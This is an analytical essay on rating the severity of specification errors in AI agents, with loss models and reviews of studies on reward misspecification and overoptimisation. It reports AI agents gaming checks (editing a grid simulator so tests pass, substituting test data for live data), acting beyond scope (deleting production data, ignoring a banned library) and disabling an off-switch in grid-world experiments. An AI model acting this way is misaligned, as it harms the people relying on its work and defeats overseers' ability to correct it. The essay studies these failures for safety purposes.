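# Rating the Severity of Specification Errors in AI Agents That Are Faster or More Expert Than Their Operators

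## What a specification error is and what a severity rating measures

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task. It plans a step, runs a command or calls a service, reads the result, adjusts the plan and repeats until it finishes or needs a person's input. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into four parts: the model, the instructions and guardrails around it (the harness), the tools, and the environment, which determines the files and systems the agent can access. Organisations now use agents to write code, edit databases and tidy cloud accounts. A person can read a chatbot's wrong answer and discard it, but an agent that misunderstands the same request may delete a record before anyone has a chance to check its work. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, call the chatbot's failure informational and the agent's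 operational.

A severity rating measures how bad a specification error would be. Organisations can use these ratings to decide which tasks an agent may do alone and which need approval. The severity depends partly on the error itself and partly on the agent's permissions, its speed and its operator, which here means the person or team that instructs the agent and is responsible for supervising it.

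### Specification errors, misreadings and substitutions

A specification error is a gap between what the operator wanted and the task the agent carries out. The instruction may be wrong or incomplete, or the agent may misread it. The idea is older than today's agents. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) describes a failure of specification as a system "trying to achieve something subtly different from what the designer or operator intended". Its examples mostly concern goals built into software, such as an imagined power-dispatch program that chases high prices in a heat wave and wears out the turbines because nobody included wear in its goal. Operators give an agent a new goal in ordinary language with every instruction, so a gap can arise each time.

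A misreading is a specification error in which the agent settles on an interpretation that the operator did not intend. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) describes how an agent given a request with several possible readings commits to one and acts on it without asking. In the paper's example, the agent pays overdue requests automatically, although the user never said to pay them and might have preferred to reject them or hear about them. An agent can also misread which object the task refers to. For example, an engineer writes "reset the database", meaning the test copy, and the agent resets the production database, which customers use.

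In a substitution, the agent replaces the requested method, target, data set or goal with a different one, and the result looks like the completed task. For example, a developer bans a library because of its licence, but the agent uses it anyway and the program passes all its tests. Or an analyst asks for a report on live sales data, and the agent can't connect to the live system, so it fills the charts with test data. The agent need not have misunderstood the request, since the developer may have stated the ban plainly.

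Both patterns turn up in ordinary work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions and extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. Misread intent appeared in about 27% of the episodes, and in 44% of these cases the developer had left a consequential gap in the prompt. Many of the misreadings were plausible. One agent, for example, took "pagination" to mean infinite scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages. Violations of an explicit constraint were more common, at 38%, and the paper attributes nearly three quarters of them to a failure to follow a clearly received instruction. The banned library belongs among these violations, but the category is wider than substitution and also includes agents that kept asking for confirmation after the developer told them to stop.

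Which part of the instruction is missing also matters. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, built a benchmark of 69 software-operations tasks, many of them clean-up jobs, and varied only the wording of the instruction. It could leave unclear what to do, which object to act on, or whether the action would affect a contained or a shared system. When the instruction named a unique target, the agent did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which it acted. With the vaguest targets, it did so in 8.6% of such runs and touched a wrong object in 75.1%. Vague wording about the action did less harm, because an agent could often infer the intent when the target was clear. The runs used Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4, so the rates do not describe the strongest models of 2026.

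### What does not count

Plain incompetence is failing at the right task, as when an agent writes the function the developer asked for but the function crashes. A practical way to distinguish this from a specification error is to ask whether the operator would have been satisfied if every step had worked as planned. If not, the fault is a specification error.

The test does not settle every case. Tang and colleagues have a separate category for agents that understand the request but misdiagnose the technical situation, for instance by blaming a cache for a fault in one file. It can be hard to tell from a chat log whether an agent misunderstood the request or the system. The study's two human annotators agreed on the cause of an episode only 65% of the time.

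Misuse is easier to distinguish from a specification error, which involves neither an attacker nor an ill-willed operator. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, distinguishes a failure, in which the agent does its job badly or harmfully, from a vulnerability, which an attacker exploits, and from abuse, in which someone uses the agent for harmful purposes. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) similarly distinguishes between computer-operating agents that obey malicious instructions hidden in a web page and those that cause harm through their own limitations. Misuse and specification errors can cause damage that looks the same, but estimating their likelihood requires starting from different facts, because an attacker chooses the moment and the target.

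### Two ways to outmatch an operator

Operators often use an agent because it knows more about the task than they do. Shavit and colleagues list work beyond the user's own skills, such as specialised coding, among the benefits of agents. But an operator who could not have written a command may be unable to tell that it is wrong, so their approval adds little protection.

An agent can also outmatch its operator without knowing more, by acting faster than the operator can respond. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, pointed out that machines may outrun people in a task without exceeding their intelligence, so that criticism of the machine arrives after the task is over. He compared this to a driver who reacts only after the car has hit the wall. He thought an imperfectly communicated purpose was most dangerous when the machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable"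 that nobody can intervene before it is complete.

Speed and expertise are independent advantages. An agent's speed reduces the time its operator has to react, while a gap in knowledge reduces the operator's ability to use that time. A simple clean-up script has less expertise than any storage engineer but can still empty a directory before the engineer can intervene. An agent that drafts a database migration for a novice may have far more expertise than the novice, but a week of review leaves time to find someone who understands the plan.

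### Action space, speed, reach and irreversibility

The action space is the set of actions an agent can take with its tools and permissions. In Anthropic's example, a model without access to the expense software can read a receipt but cannot file it. Permissions do not always limit what an agent can bring about, however. Shavit and colleagues note that an agent barred from an action but allowed to send email could persuade a person to take the action for it.

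Speed is the rate at which the agent's actions take effect. Raters must consider it together with the stopping time, which is the time between the error's first effect and someone halting the agent. An agent that makes one deletion a second can make 300 deletions in a stopping time of five minutes.

Reach is the number of records, systems or people that the agent's actions can affect. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a failure that Microsoft's AI Red Team catalogued, in which an agent asked to "get rid of" one record deletes the whole table. Reach also grows when many copies of one system run at once, because a single flaw then appears everywhere the system is in use, as Arnold and Toner observe.

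Irreversibility is the degree to which an action's effects cannot be undone in time and at acceptable cost. It can therefore depend on when someone notices the error. Shavit and colleagues imagine an assistant that is supposed to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake but books an expensive flight to Japan instead. The user could have reversed the booking during the refund period but notices it only after that period has passed.

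### One misreading in three settings

The following example is invented, though agents have deleted real production data. An operator tells an agent to "remove unused storage from the test environment". The cloud account contains a volume (a virtual disk) that two other teams share. Once a week, they attach it to a machine, run a job and detach it. The operator meant storage that nobody needs, but the agent takes "unused" to mean not attached to a running machine. The shared volume fits that description on the day the agent checks. Every command the agent then issues is correct for the task as it understood it.

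In setting A, the agent proposes commands, and an expert who knows the storage system approves or refuses each one.

In setting B, the agent acts alone and has permissions only within the test environment. The system keeps snapshots (copies of a volume at one moment) for thirty days, and the agent cannot delete them.

In setting C, the agent acts alone with credentials for the whole account, and the operator does not know the storage system. No technical control confines the agent to the test environment. Once the agent deletes the volume, its snapshots belong to no existing disk, so the agent can delete them too under the same reading of "unused".

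In A, the agent is neither faster nor more expert than the expert operating it, as long as the expert actually reads the commands. In B, it is faster than its operator, who may know the system well. In C, it is both faster and more expert.

### What the rating describes

Severity is how bad the outcome is if the error occurs and takes effect. Likelihood is the probability that the error occurs and takes effect, per task or per period. Detectability is the chance that someone notices the error before its effects are complete, and controllability is the chance that a person who notices can still prevent the harm. Safety engineers have several named scales for these quantities, but words are enough for the storage example.

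| | Setting A | Setting B | Setting C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Low, because the expert can refuse the command | High | High |
| Severity | Loss of one volume, serious if no copy exists | A failed weekly job and a restore, with recent changes lost | Permanent loss of the volume, possibly of others |
| Detectability | High, before anything happens | High, because the weekly job fails while the snapshot still exists | Low, because the job fails after the loss |
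| Controllability | High: a refusal is enough | High: the snapshot brings the volume back | Low: the operator does not know what to stop or restore |

In setting A, the expert's review makes the deletion less likely but does little to reduce its severity. If the expert is busy and approves the command, the volume is gone. In setting B, the deletion goes through almost every time the agent misreads the instruction, but it only sets work back by a few hours. A single label such as "medium risk" could fit both settings, but it would hide that A needs an attentive reviewer and B needs working snapshots.

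Controllability assumes that someone has noticed the problem, so the chance that a person prevents the harm is detectability multiplied by controllability. If an alarm catches 90% of wrong deletions but only one alarm in ten leaves time to act, people prevent 9% of the losses. An off switch is of little use to an operator who does not know when to press it. Wiener illustrated this with two illnesses. A paralysed patient cannot move, while a patient with ataxia has sound muscles but still falls over because he gets no reliable signal about the position of his limbs.

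A likelihood estimate also needs a stated denominator. Ji and colleagues found that agents acted on a wrong object or beyond the necessary scope in 55.8 to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. Over all runs, including those in which the agent asked a question or stopped, the range was 27.0 to 46.3%. The first range suits a rating that covers actions taken, and the second suits one that covers instructions given.

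The same benchmark gives a reason to estimate likelihood and severity separately. Agents were about as ready to guess when the stakes were higher, acting in 64.0% of runs when the wording placed the operation on a shared or production system and 65.5% when it described a contained one. The type of task made a much larger difference. Agents exceeded the necessary scope in 14 to 38% of runs on tasks that change one bounded object, such as a build file. On tasks that work through shared controls, the rates were 60% for deployment and traffic and 77% for infrastructure and monitoring. The 77% figure is shaky because the paper counts seven tasks of that type in one place and three in another. These rates measure only how often agents overstepped, so the harm from each overstep needs its own estimate.

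A record of mild outcomes is therefore evidence only about the setting that produced it. Tang and colleagues found that in 90.5% of their episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust. Their method counts an error only if a developer noticed it and objected, and 91% of the errors with a logged resolution took explicit pushback to resolve. The developers were doing much of the work that the expert does in setting A. It would be a mistake to apply the 90.5% figure to setting C, where an unnoticed error would never enter such a record.

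Even damage that has already happened is hard to grade. Tang and colleagues used five severity labels, based mainly on whether the agent had harmed the system and how easily the harm could be reversed. Two researchers who labelled the same 100 episodes chose the same severity 71% of the time. The language model that labelled the full set matched the researchers' agreed answers 64% of the time.

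## How speed, reach and irreversibility enter the size of the loss

In the storage example, the same misreading causes the loss of a few hours of work in one setting and a whole volume in another. The formula below helps to separate the causes of that difference. It is an aid to reasoning, not a published law, and its figures are invented.

### A simple loss model

Suppose an agent has misread an instruction and starts changing the wrong items, such as customer records. It affects r items per second, and the stopping time is T seconds. The agent's reach is N items. Each affected item costs v, and the operator can recover a share q of that cost, for instance by restoring a backup. The loss is then:

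Loss = v × (1 − q) × min(r × T, N)

The last term is the smaller of two numbers: the items the agent could get through before someone halts it, and the items it can reach at all. The expected loss also depends on how often the error occurs and takes effect:

Expected loss per task = p × (1 − d) × loss

Here p is the chance that the agent misreads the task, and d is the chance that someone catches the misreading before it has any effect. d is narrower than detectability, which also covers errors that someone notices while the damage is still spreading. Noticing an error at that stage shortens T.

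Safety engineers commonly define risk by both probability and severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies such a definition from an international standards guide to AI. The guide calls risk a "combination" of the two, which leaves open whether to multiply them.

Suppose the stopping time is 60 seconds, the cost is $5 an item, the recoverable share is 0.9 and the reach is 10,000 items. An agent that affects 2 items a second damages 120 items, and the loss is $60. An agent that affects 400 items a second could damage 24,000 in that time, but it can reach only 10,000. Its loss is therefore $5,000, about 83 times as large, although it is 200 times as fast.

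| Items per second | Items affected in 60 seconds | Loss if 90% is recoverable | Loss if nothing is recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | $60 | $600 |
| 100 | 6,000 | $3,000 | $30,000 |
| 400 | 10,000 (everything in reach) | $5,000 | $50,000 |

Reach starts to limit the loss at about 167 items a second. Above that speed, a faster agent does no more damage, but it leaves less time to prevent any. At 400 items a second, the agent finishes in 25 seconds, so cutting the stopping time from 60 seconds to 30 saves nothing, while cutting it to 10 saves $3,000. Narrowing permissions so that the agent can reach only 1,000 items caps the loss at $500, however slow the operator is. With the slow agent, halving the stopping time halves the loss to $30, but cutting the reach to 1,000 items changes nothing because the operator stops the agent before it gets that far.

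The rate r is measured in items, not commands. In the failure that Microsoft's red team catalogued, one command deletes a whole table, so the agent reaches the cap at once. The shared storage volume is similar. Because only one item is at stake, halting the agent after the command has run is useless, and the operator can only stop the command beforehand, deny the permission or keep a copy.

### When the agent that errs less costs more

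A more capable agent may misread fewer instructions and also work faster. Suppose the slow agent from the table misreads one task in 100, the fast one misreads one in 1,000, and nobody catches either agent's errors beforehand. The slow agent's expected loss is 0.01 × $60, or $0.60 per task. The fast agent's is 0.001 × $5,000, or $5 per task, which is about eight times as much even though it makes a tenth of the errors.

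The fast agent has the lower expected loss only if this condition holds:

p(slow) ÷ p(fast) > [(1 − d(fast)) × loss(fast)] ÷ [(1 − d(slow)) × loss(slow)]

If people catch the two agents' errors equally often, the right-hand side is the ratio of the losses, so the fast agent must misread instructions less than 1/83 as often as the slow one. A gap in expertise can raise the break-even ratio above 83. If the operator catches half of the slow agent's errors but only a tenth of the fast agent's, because the fast agent's plans are harder to follow, the break-even ratio is 150.

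The result can change when losses are counted per day instead of per task. A fast agent that completes ten times as many tasks as the slow one makes the same number of misreadings a day, but its expected daily loss is 83 times as large. Better backups can reverse the comparison. If the fast agent's operator can recover 99% of the cost instead of 90%, the loss from a misreading falls to $500 and the expected loss per task to $0.50, below the slow agent's $0.60.

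Two agents with the same expected loss can need different precautions. The fast agent would match the slow one's $0.60 if it misread about one task in 8,300. Its operator would then go a long time without trouble before losing $5,000, and could learn little about the risk from an error-free first thousand tasks.

### What happens to a goal that the objective omits

The loss formula assumes that an agent is already acting on the wrong items. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when pursuing an incomplete objective does harm in the first place. In their model, a robot can change a world that has L attributes, and a human wants more of each. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all be high, and each has a lowest possible value. The human gives the robot a proxy objective that covers only J of the L attributes, where J < L. The robot then changes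 the world step by step to raise the proxy as high as it can.

If this process settles in a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four values, and their squares may add up to at most 100. Suppose all four start at 5, which gives a utility of 20. A proxy that adds up only revenue and engagement quality is highest when each of those is about 7.1 and the other two are at zero. Maximizing the proxy therefore raises it from 10 to 14.1 but lowers utility from 20 to 14.1.

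The paper's main theorem gives the condition under which the human's utility can fall without limit. Optimising the proxy eventually brings utility down to any given level or below, provided that an omitted attribute can itself fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy exactly when, for every level of utility, the feasible states worth at least that much to the human form a closed and bounded set. In other words, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad.

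Diminishing returns can be enough to produce this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility the human gains from it per unit of resource. Their theorem applies if sensitivity falls towards zero as an attribute grows, utility and resource use both add up attribute by attribute, and each extra unit of an attribute always uses some minimum amount of resources. The robot then keeps adding to what the human has in plenty by taking resources from what has become scarce.

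The lowest value the omitted attribute can take limits the loss here, as reach does in the loss formula. An agent that deletes stored data cannot leave fewer than zero copies, which limits the damage, and restricting its permissions lowers that limit. The loss can be unlimited only if the attribute can fall very far and the agent never stops optimising. An agent told to remove unused volumes stops when it has removed them. The theorem therefore explains why more optimisation can turn a gain into a loss, but it doesn't provide an estimate for a single task.

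Reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), had a similar reservation. The meta-review lists concerns about how the results apply to current real-world settings and about conditions that were hard to follow. One reviewer's summary of the theorem was roughly that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if an arbitrarily bad region exists. On that reading, the practical task is to find out whether the agent's permissions include such a region.

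Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some changes to the set-up remove the problem. If the robot leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, any gain on a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain for the human. They admit such a robot is hard to build, because it would have to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things.

Their other remedy is to let the human step in at regular intervals, either to revise the proxy or to switch the robot off. This alone doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because in the worst case the robot gives up a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain on the proxy, and the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. The guarantee requires a robot that converts everything it takes from omitted attributes into gains on the proxy, and a human who includes the attributes with the highest sensitivity in the proxy. Every gain on the proxy is then a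 real gain, as long as the world stays close to its current state.

Speed matters because the robot can leave that safe region between two interventions. If it changes the world at a rate of at most ε and the human steps in every δ seconds, it moves the world by at most ε × δ between interventions. The guarantee holds as long as that distance fits inside the safe region. This product has the same form as r × T in the loss formula, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell likewise conclude that the robot must not change the world too quickly for people to react. It must also leave the human able to revise its objective. In the model, combining regular revision with protection of the omitted attributes leads to the best possible state for the human, but this requires the demanding assumptions of both methods.

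### Does harm need competence?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) model a designer who fixes an objective that scores outcomes, and an agent that knows its environment well and maximises that objective. The objective contains only limited information about what the designer wants. They prove that a safe objective needs a minimum number of bits. This minimum grows with roughly the amount of information needed to pick out one safe outcome, and with the number of safe outcomes the designer must list before one of them turns out to be attainable. For a coding agent that runs a company's software, they think the list could run to millions or billions of outcomes.

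Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its objective penalizes power outages and rewards passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes put the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that did nothing would have left the grid as it was, and one that acted at random would probably not have gotten any code changes accepted.

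Marklund and colleagues conclude that catastrophe comes from competence rather than incompetence. They also prove that, under a mild condition, an agent with a suitable proxy and the right limit on its capability does better than an uninformed agent, even when the designer can supply very little information. More capability can therefore help up to some point and do harm beyond it.

The argument depends on barriers that a real deployment may lack. The random agent is harmless in the grid example partly because someone has to accept its code. An agent that can write directly to production needs little competence to do damage. Other assumptions also favour the pessimistic result. The main theorem assumes that the agent can learn nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of another, although a second version groups similar outcomes together. The argument also assumes that the designer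 cannot correct the objective later. Marklund and colleagues note that today's systems usually run with fixed parameters and do not explicitly optimise such an objective once deployed. Experiments that vary an agent's strength are a better guide to how fast losses grow in practice.

### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

The loss formula counts irreversibility only as a low value of q. This leaves out the loss of choices that the operator may want after learning more. In 1974, writing about the development of natural areas, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued that keeping a choice open has a value of its own when better information may arrive later. This is known as option value.

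The storage example shows how large that value can be. Suppose that deleting an apparently unused volume saves $600 in storage fees over a year, but another team has a 10% chance of needing it, in which case losing it would cost $5,000. Deleting it today has an expected gain of $600 − 0.1 × $5,000, or $100. Any team that needs the volume attaches it once a week, so waiting a week would show whether anyone uses it, at a cost of $12 in fees. If the operator then deletes it only when nobody does, the expected gain is 0.9 × $588, or about $529. An agent that deletes the volume today therefore loses about $429 in expected value.

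Now suppose the operator can restore the volume for $50. Deleting it today brings $600 if nobody needs it and costs $50 if somebody does, for an expected gain of $535. Waiting a week is no longer worthwhile, because the delay was valuable only when the deletion was permanent.

The order of an agent's actions matters for the same reason. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that an early irreversible action in a long task limits which corrections are still possible, so the loss it causes includes everything that follows from it. If the agent deletes the volume in its second step and then rewrites the weekly job to run without it, the operator has to deal with both changes, and a rating that counts only the deletion will be too low.

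### Measuring lost options

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, developed a method called attainable utility preservation, which puts a number on lost options. The agent has a main goal and a set of auxiliary goals, which need not resemble anything the designer wants. Before each action, it asks how well it could still achieve each auxiliary goal if it took the action, and how well if it did nothing. The penalty is the sum of the differences:

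Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Here s is the current state, a is the action, and Qᵢ is the best total reward the agent can still expect on auxiliary goal i. The agent maximises its main reward minus λ × penalty ÷ scale, where λ sets how cautious the agent is and the scale is typically the sum of the Q-values after doing nothing.

An agent managing the storage account might have three auxiliary goals: run the weekly job, recover last month's data and create a new volume. Each is worth 10 if the agent does nothing. Deleting the shared volume reduces the first two to zero, for a penalty of 20 and a scaled penalty of 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. Moving the volume to cheaper, slower storage reduces the same two goals to 9, for a scaled penalty of 0.07. If either action earns a main reward of 0.5 and λ is 1, deletion scores −0.17 and moving the volume scores 0.43. The agent therefore moves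 the volume, even though nobody told it that the weekly job matters.

Turner expected this to work because many goals depend on the same things. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, including goals the designer forgot to mention. He tested the idea in five small grid worlds, with randomly generated auxiliary goals. An ordinary learning agent caused the unwanted side effect in three of them. It pushed a crate into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it, bumped into a person and disabled its own off-switch. The full version of the method, which looked nine steps ahead, avoided the side effects in all five. He used 30 random goals by default, but five were enough.

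The failures of weaker versions of Turner's method can help in rating severity. One version compared the results of acting and not acting only one step ahead. An agent using it disabled the off-switch, because the shutdown came later than that step. A rater who checks the storage account just after a deletion would likewise miss the weekly job that fails on Friday. Another version penalised only losses of ability, and its agent also disabled the switch, since an agent loses no ability by staying on. Turner's full method therefore counts gains as well as losses.

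The method has limits outside these worlds. Its level of caution, set by λ, has to be tuned. With λ above 1, the basic version of the agent never reached the goal, and with a low λ the side effects came back. Turner later applied the method to larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, but these are still simulations with clear rules. The formula also measures what the agent could still achieve, rather than what the operator could, so an agent with its own copy of the data would lose little by deleting the operator's. For a severity rating, it is better to count how many of the operator's plausible next tasks the action would make impossible or harder.

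### Do the factors really multiply?

The loss formula multiplies its terms, so the loss is zero if any term is zero. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) object to this kind of rule for AI risk in general, arguing that multiplication needs a separate justification for each route to harm. An agent without direct access to outside systems can still cause harm if people act on its output, and a single action can have lasting effects after the agent has stopped. Both points apply to the formula. Halting an agent ends T, but it does not recall an email or stop another program that has already used the wrong data.

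When the rate is steady, multiplying r by T gives the number of items damaged, but multiplying averages of r and T taken over many tasks can give the wrong result. Touzet and colleagues warn that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies between the probabilities of events, and speed and stopping time can also depend on each other. Suppose that in half of all tasks, an agent works at 2 items a second while someone watches, and stopping it takes 20 seconds. In the other half, it works unattended at 100 items a second, and stopping it takes 100 seconds. The average speed is 51 items a second and the average stopping time is 60 seconds, and multiplying them gives 3,060 damaged items per misreading. The true average is 5,020, because the agent works fastest in the tasks where it takes longest to stop.

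Likelihood and detection can also be correlated. On plain tasks, an agent might misread 1% of instructions and the operator might catch 90% of the errors. On obscure tasks, the agent might misread 9% and the operator might catch 10%. If the two kinds of task are equally common, 4.1% of tasks end in an error that nobody catches in advance, while multiplying the averages gives 2.5%. Multiplying averages can also overstate losses, as it will for an organisation that lets agents work at full speed only where it keeps good backups, because high r then occurs together with high q.

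The remaining terms also vary. Deleting one of three copies of a file does almost no damage, but deleting the last copy destroys the file, so v depends on what the agent has already deleted. The recoverable share, q, depends on when someone notices the loss, not on T. If snapshots expire after thirty days, q can be close to 1 on day 30 and zero on day 31. Backups can also be lost along with the data. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that safeguards that look separate may share infrastructure, and in setting C the agent's credentials covered both the snapshots and the volume.

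Damage also levels off, abruptly in the loss formula, when the agent runs out of items. Sienicki and Sienicki sketch a smoother alternative, an S-shaped score between zero and one in which several factors together can raise the risk steeply before the curve flattens. They present it only as an uncalibrated illustration. With either shape, a rater cannot assume that doubling the speed doubles the loss without knowing how close the agent is to the limit.

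Some gaps in a specification do no harm. If an operator asks for the cheapest supplier and the agent compares prices in cents instead of dollars, every score changes but the ranking stays the same. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, a gap can matter only if at least one of the plans that score best under the written objective is unacceptable to the human. Even then, permissions or another safeguard may block the plan.

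They also give a bound on the damage. Suppose the written objective gets the value of each available plan wrong by at most ε. The plan it ranks highest is then at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the objective may overrate the chosen plan by ε and underrate the best plan by ε. If no plan's value is off by more than $100, the chosen plan is worth at most $200 less than the best one. The bound holds only if the error limit applies to every available plan, including those nobody has tested. An objective can be accurate on ordinary plans and badly wrong about an extreme one that only a strong optimiser would find. The human's own valuation must also count the severe outcomes, or the bound does not cover them.

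This result and the theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which every omission eventually becomes harmful, seem to conflict because they rest on different assumptions. In the theorem, each omitted attribute uses resources that the robot could use for its proxy, and the attribute's value can fall too far for any small ε to cover the error. An agent that corrects a spelling mistake in a document has nothing to gain from the customer database, so leaving the database out of the instruction does no harm. An agent told to cut the storage bill can save money by deleting any volume that the instruction fails to protect. This omission is dangerous because the agent has permission to delete volumes. The same instruction would be harmless if the agent could only read the account and list its contents.

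## Experiments that make the agent stronger and leave the error unchanged

To test whether a stronger agent makes a specification error more harmful, an experimenter can keep the faulty objective fixed and change only the agent. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) did this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* with reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. They trained each agent on a proxy reward that contained a plausible design mistake, then scored its behaviour with the true reward, which represented what the designer wanted. These agents took no instructions in words and were very different from today's systems. But the experiment separates the size of the loss from the chance of the error, which later studies of language models rarely do.

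### Nine faulty rewards

Across four simulations, the agents steered a few automated cars in traffic, set social-distancing rules during an epidemic, flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid and gave insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. Four of the nine faulty rewards gave the right goals the wrong weights, four used the wrong measure of what the designer wanted, and one measured speed on only part of the road. Pan and colleagues made the agents stronger mainly by enlarging their neural networks, which multiplied the number of parameters by 100 to 10,000.

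| Simulation | Fault in the proxy reward | True reward as the network grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Did not fall |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Fell abruptly |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Fell abruptly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Fell abruptly |
| Epidemic | Too small a penalty for harm to health | Did not fall |
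| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Fell abruptly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Did not fall |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Did not fall |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Fell, but not abruptly |

In the best-known case, an agent controls a car waiting on a ramp to join a highway. The designer wants short commutes but rewards high average speed. The smaller networks merged the car and slowed the others slightly, while the larger ones stopped it on the ramp for good. Invented figures show why stopping the car raises the reward. Suppose that nine cars are on the highway. If the tenth merges, all ten travel at 15 metres a second. If it stays on the ramp, nine travel at 20 and one at 0, for an average of 18. The average speed is a fifth higher, but the tenth car never completes its commute.

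The weaker agents gave little warning of the abrupt drops, so an organisation that rates a task's severity with one model can't assume the rating still holds after switching to a stronger one. Pan and colleagues also tried to catch the harmful agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted smaller agent. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one of the faulty rewards, where guessing would score 50%.

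In a second test, Pan and colleagues kept the network the same and gave a traffic agent finer control. They rounded its acceleration commands to the nearest multiple of a step size, then made the step smaller. The proxy reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell, so an operator watching the proxy would have seen nothing wrong. The wider choice of actions therefore made the error more harmful without making the agent smarter. The researchers motivate the test with a car that corrects its course every millisecond instead of every second, but they varied the precision of the actions and not their frequency, so the effect of speed remains untested.

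Better information had a similar but weaker effect. When the epidemic simulation tested more people for infection, the agent earned about the same proxy reward and a slightly lower true reward. Longer training also did harm in Riverraid. When the proxy gave smooth movement too little weight, both proxy and true reward rose at first, but true reward then declined. A larger network did no damage with that same proxy, so whether a fault does harm can depend on how the agent is made stronger.

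In the second Riverraid case, making the agent stronger improved the true reward, which was the game score. The proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Both rewards called for flying well, and larger networks flew better, so they survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints. Some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it.

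Some of the five declines were not disasters. In the epidemic simulation, the larger network tightened restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Its true reward fell because that reward also counted the political damage from acting before the public could see an outbreak. In the diabetes simulation, the larger network lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and the true reward was based on the cost to a patient with little money. At the study's prices, avoiding one emergency visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units of insulin, so many patients might prefer the "misaligned" treatment. The experiments measure whether the true reward falls, but they have no common unit for how bad the fall is.

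### Too much optimisation

A fixed error can also do more harm when the same agent optimises the flawed objective harder. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Reward models are networks that predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and developers use them to train language models. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used one large reward model in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy models on its choices and then optimised a language model against each proxy.

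They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. In both cases, the gold reward R first rose and then fell:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d measures how far optimisation has moved the output from that of the original model. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly it turns into a loss. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α ÷ 2β and falls to zero at twice that distance.

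Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25. The gold reward then peaks at 1.0, when the proxy selects from about 150 answers. With 60,000 answers, the gold reward drops to about 0.66, even though the selected answer has a higher proxy score. The constants are invented, but the range of sample sizes is realistic. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

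In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. They expected the larger model to exploit the proxy faster, but it did not. It started from a better position and gained less from optimisation, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model for both, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This complicates the results of Pan and colleagues, in which larger networks often did worse. It suggests that a rater should ask how hard a system optimises the faulty objective, since model size may be a poor guide to that.

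The comparison covers only two model sizes, both tiny by current standards. Gao and colleagues thought these models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warn that their curves may not hold for models that can. The gold reward is also a model, so the experiment cannot detect where its scores differ from what people prefer.

Later work adds a case in which a model's weakness causes the harm. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a 2024 follow-up, studied methods that train directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. It found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, and that smaller models relied more heavily on crude features such as answer length.

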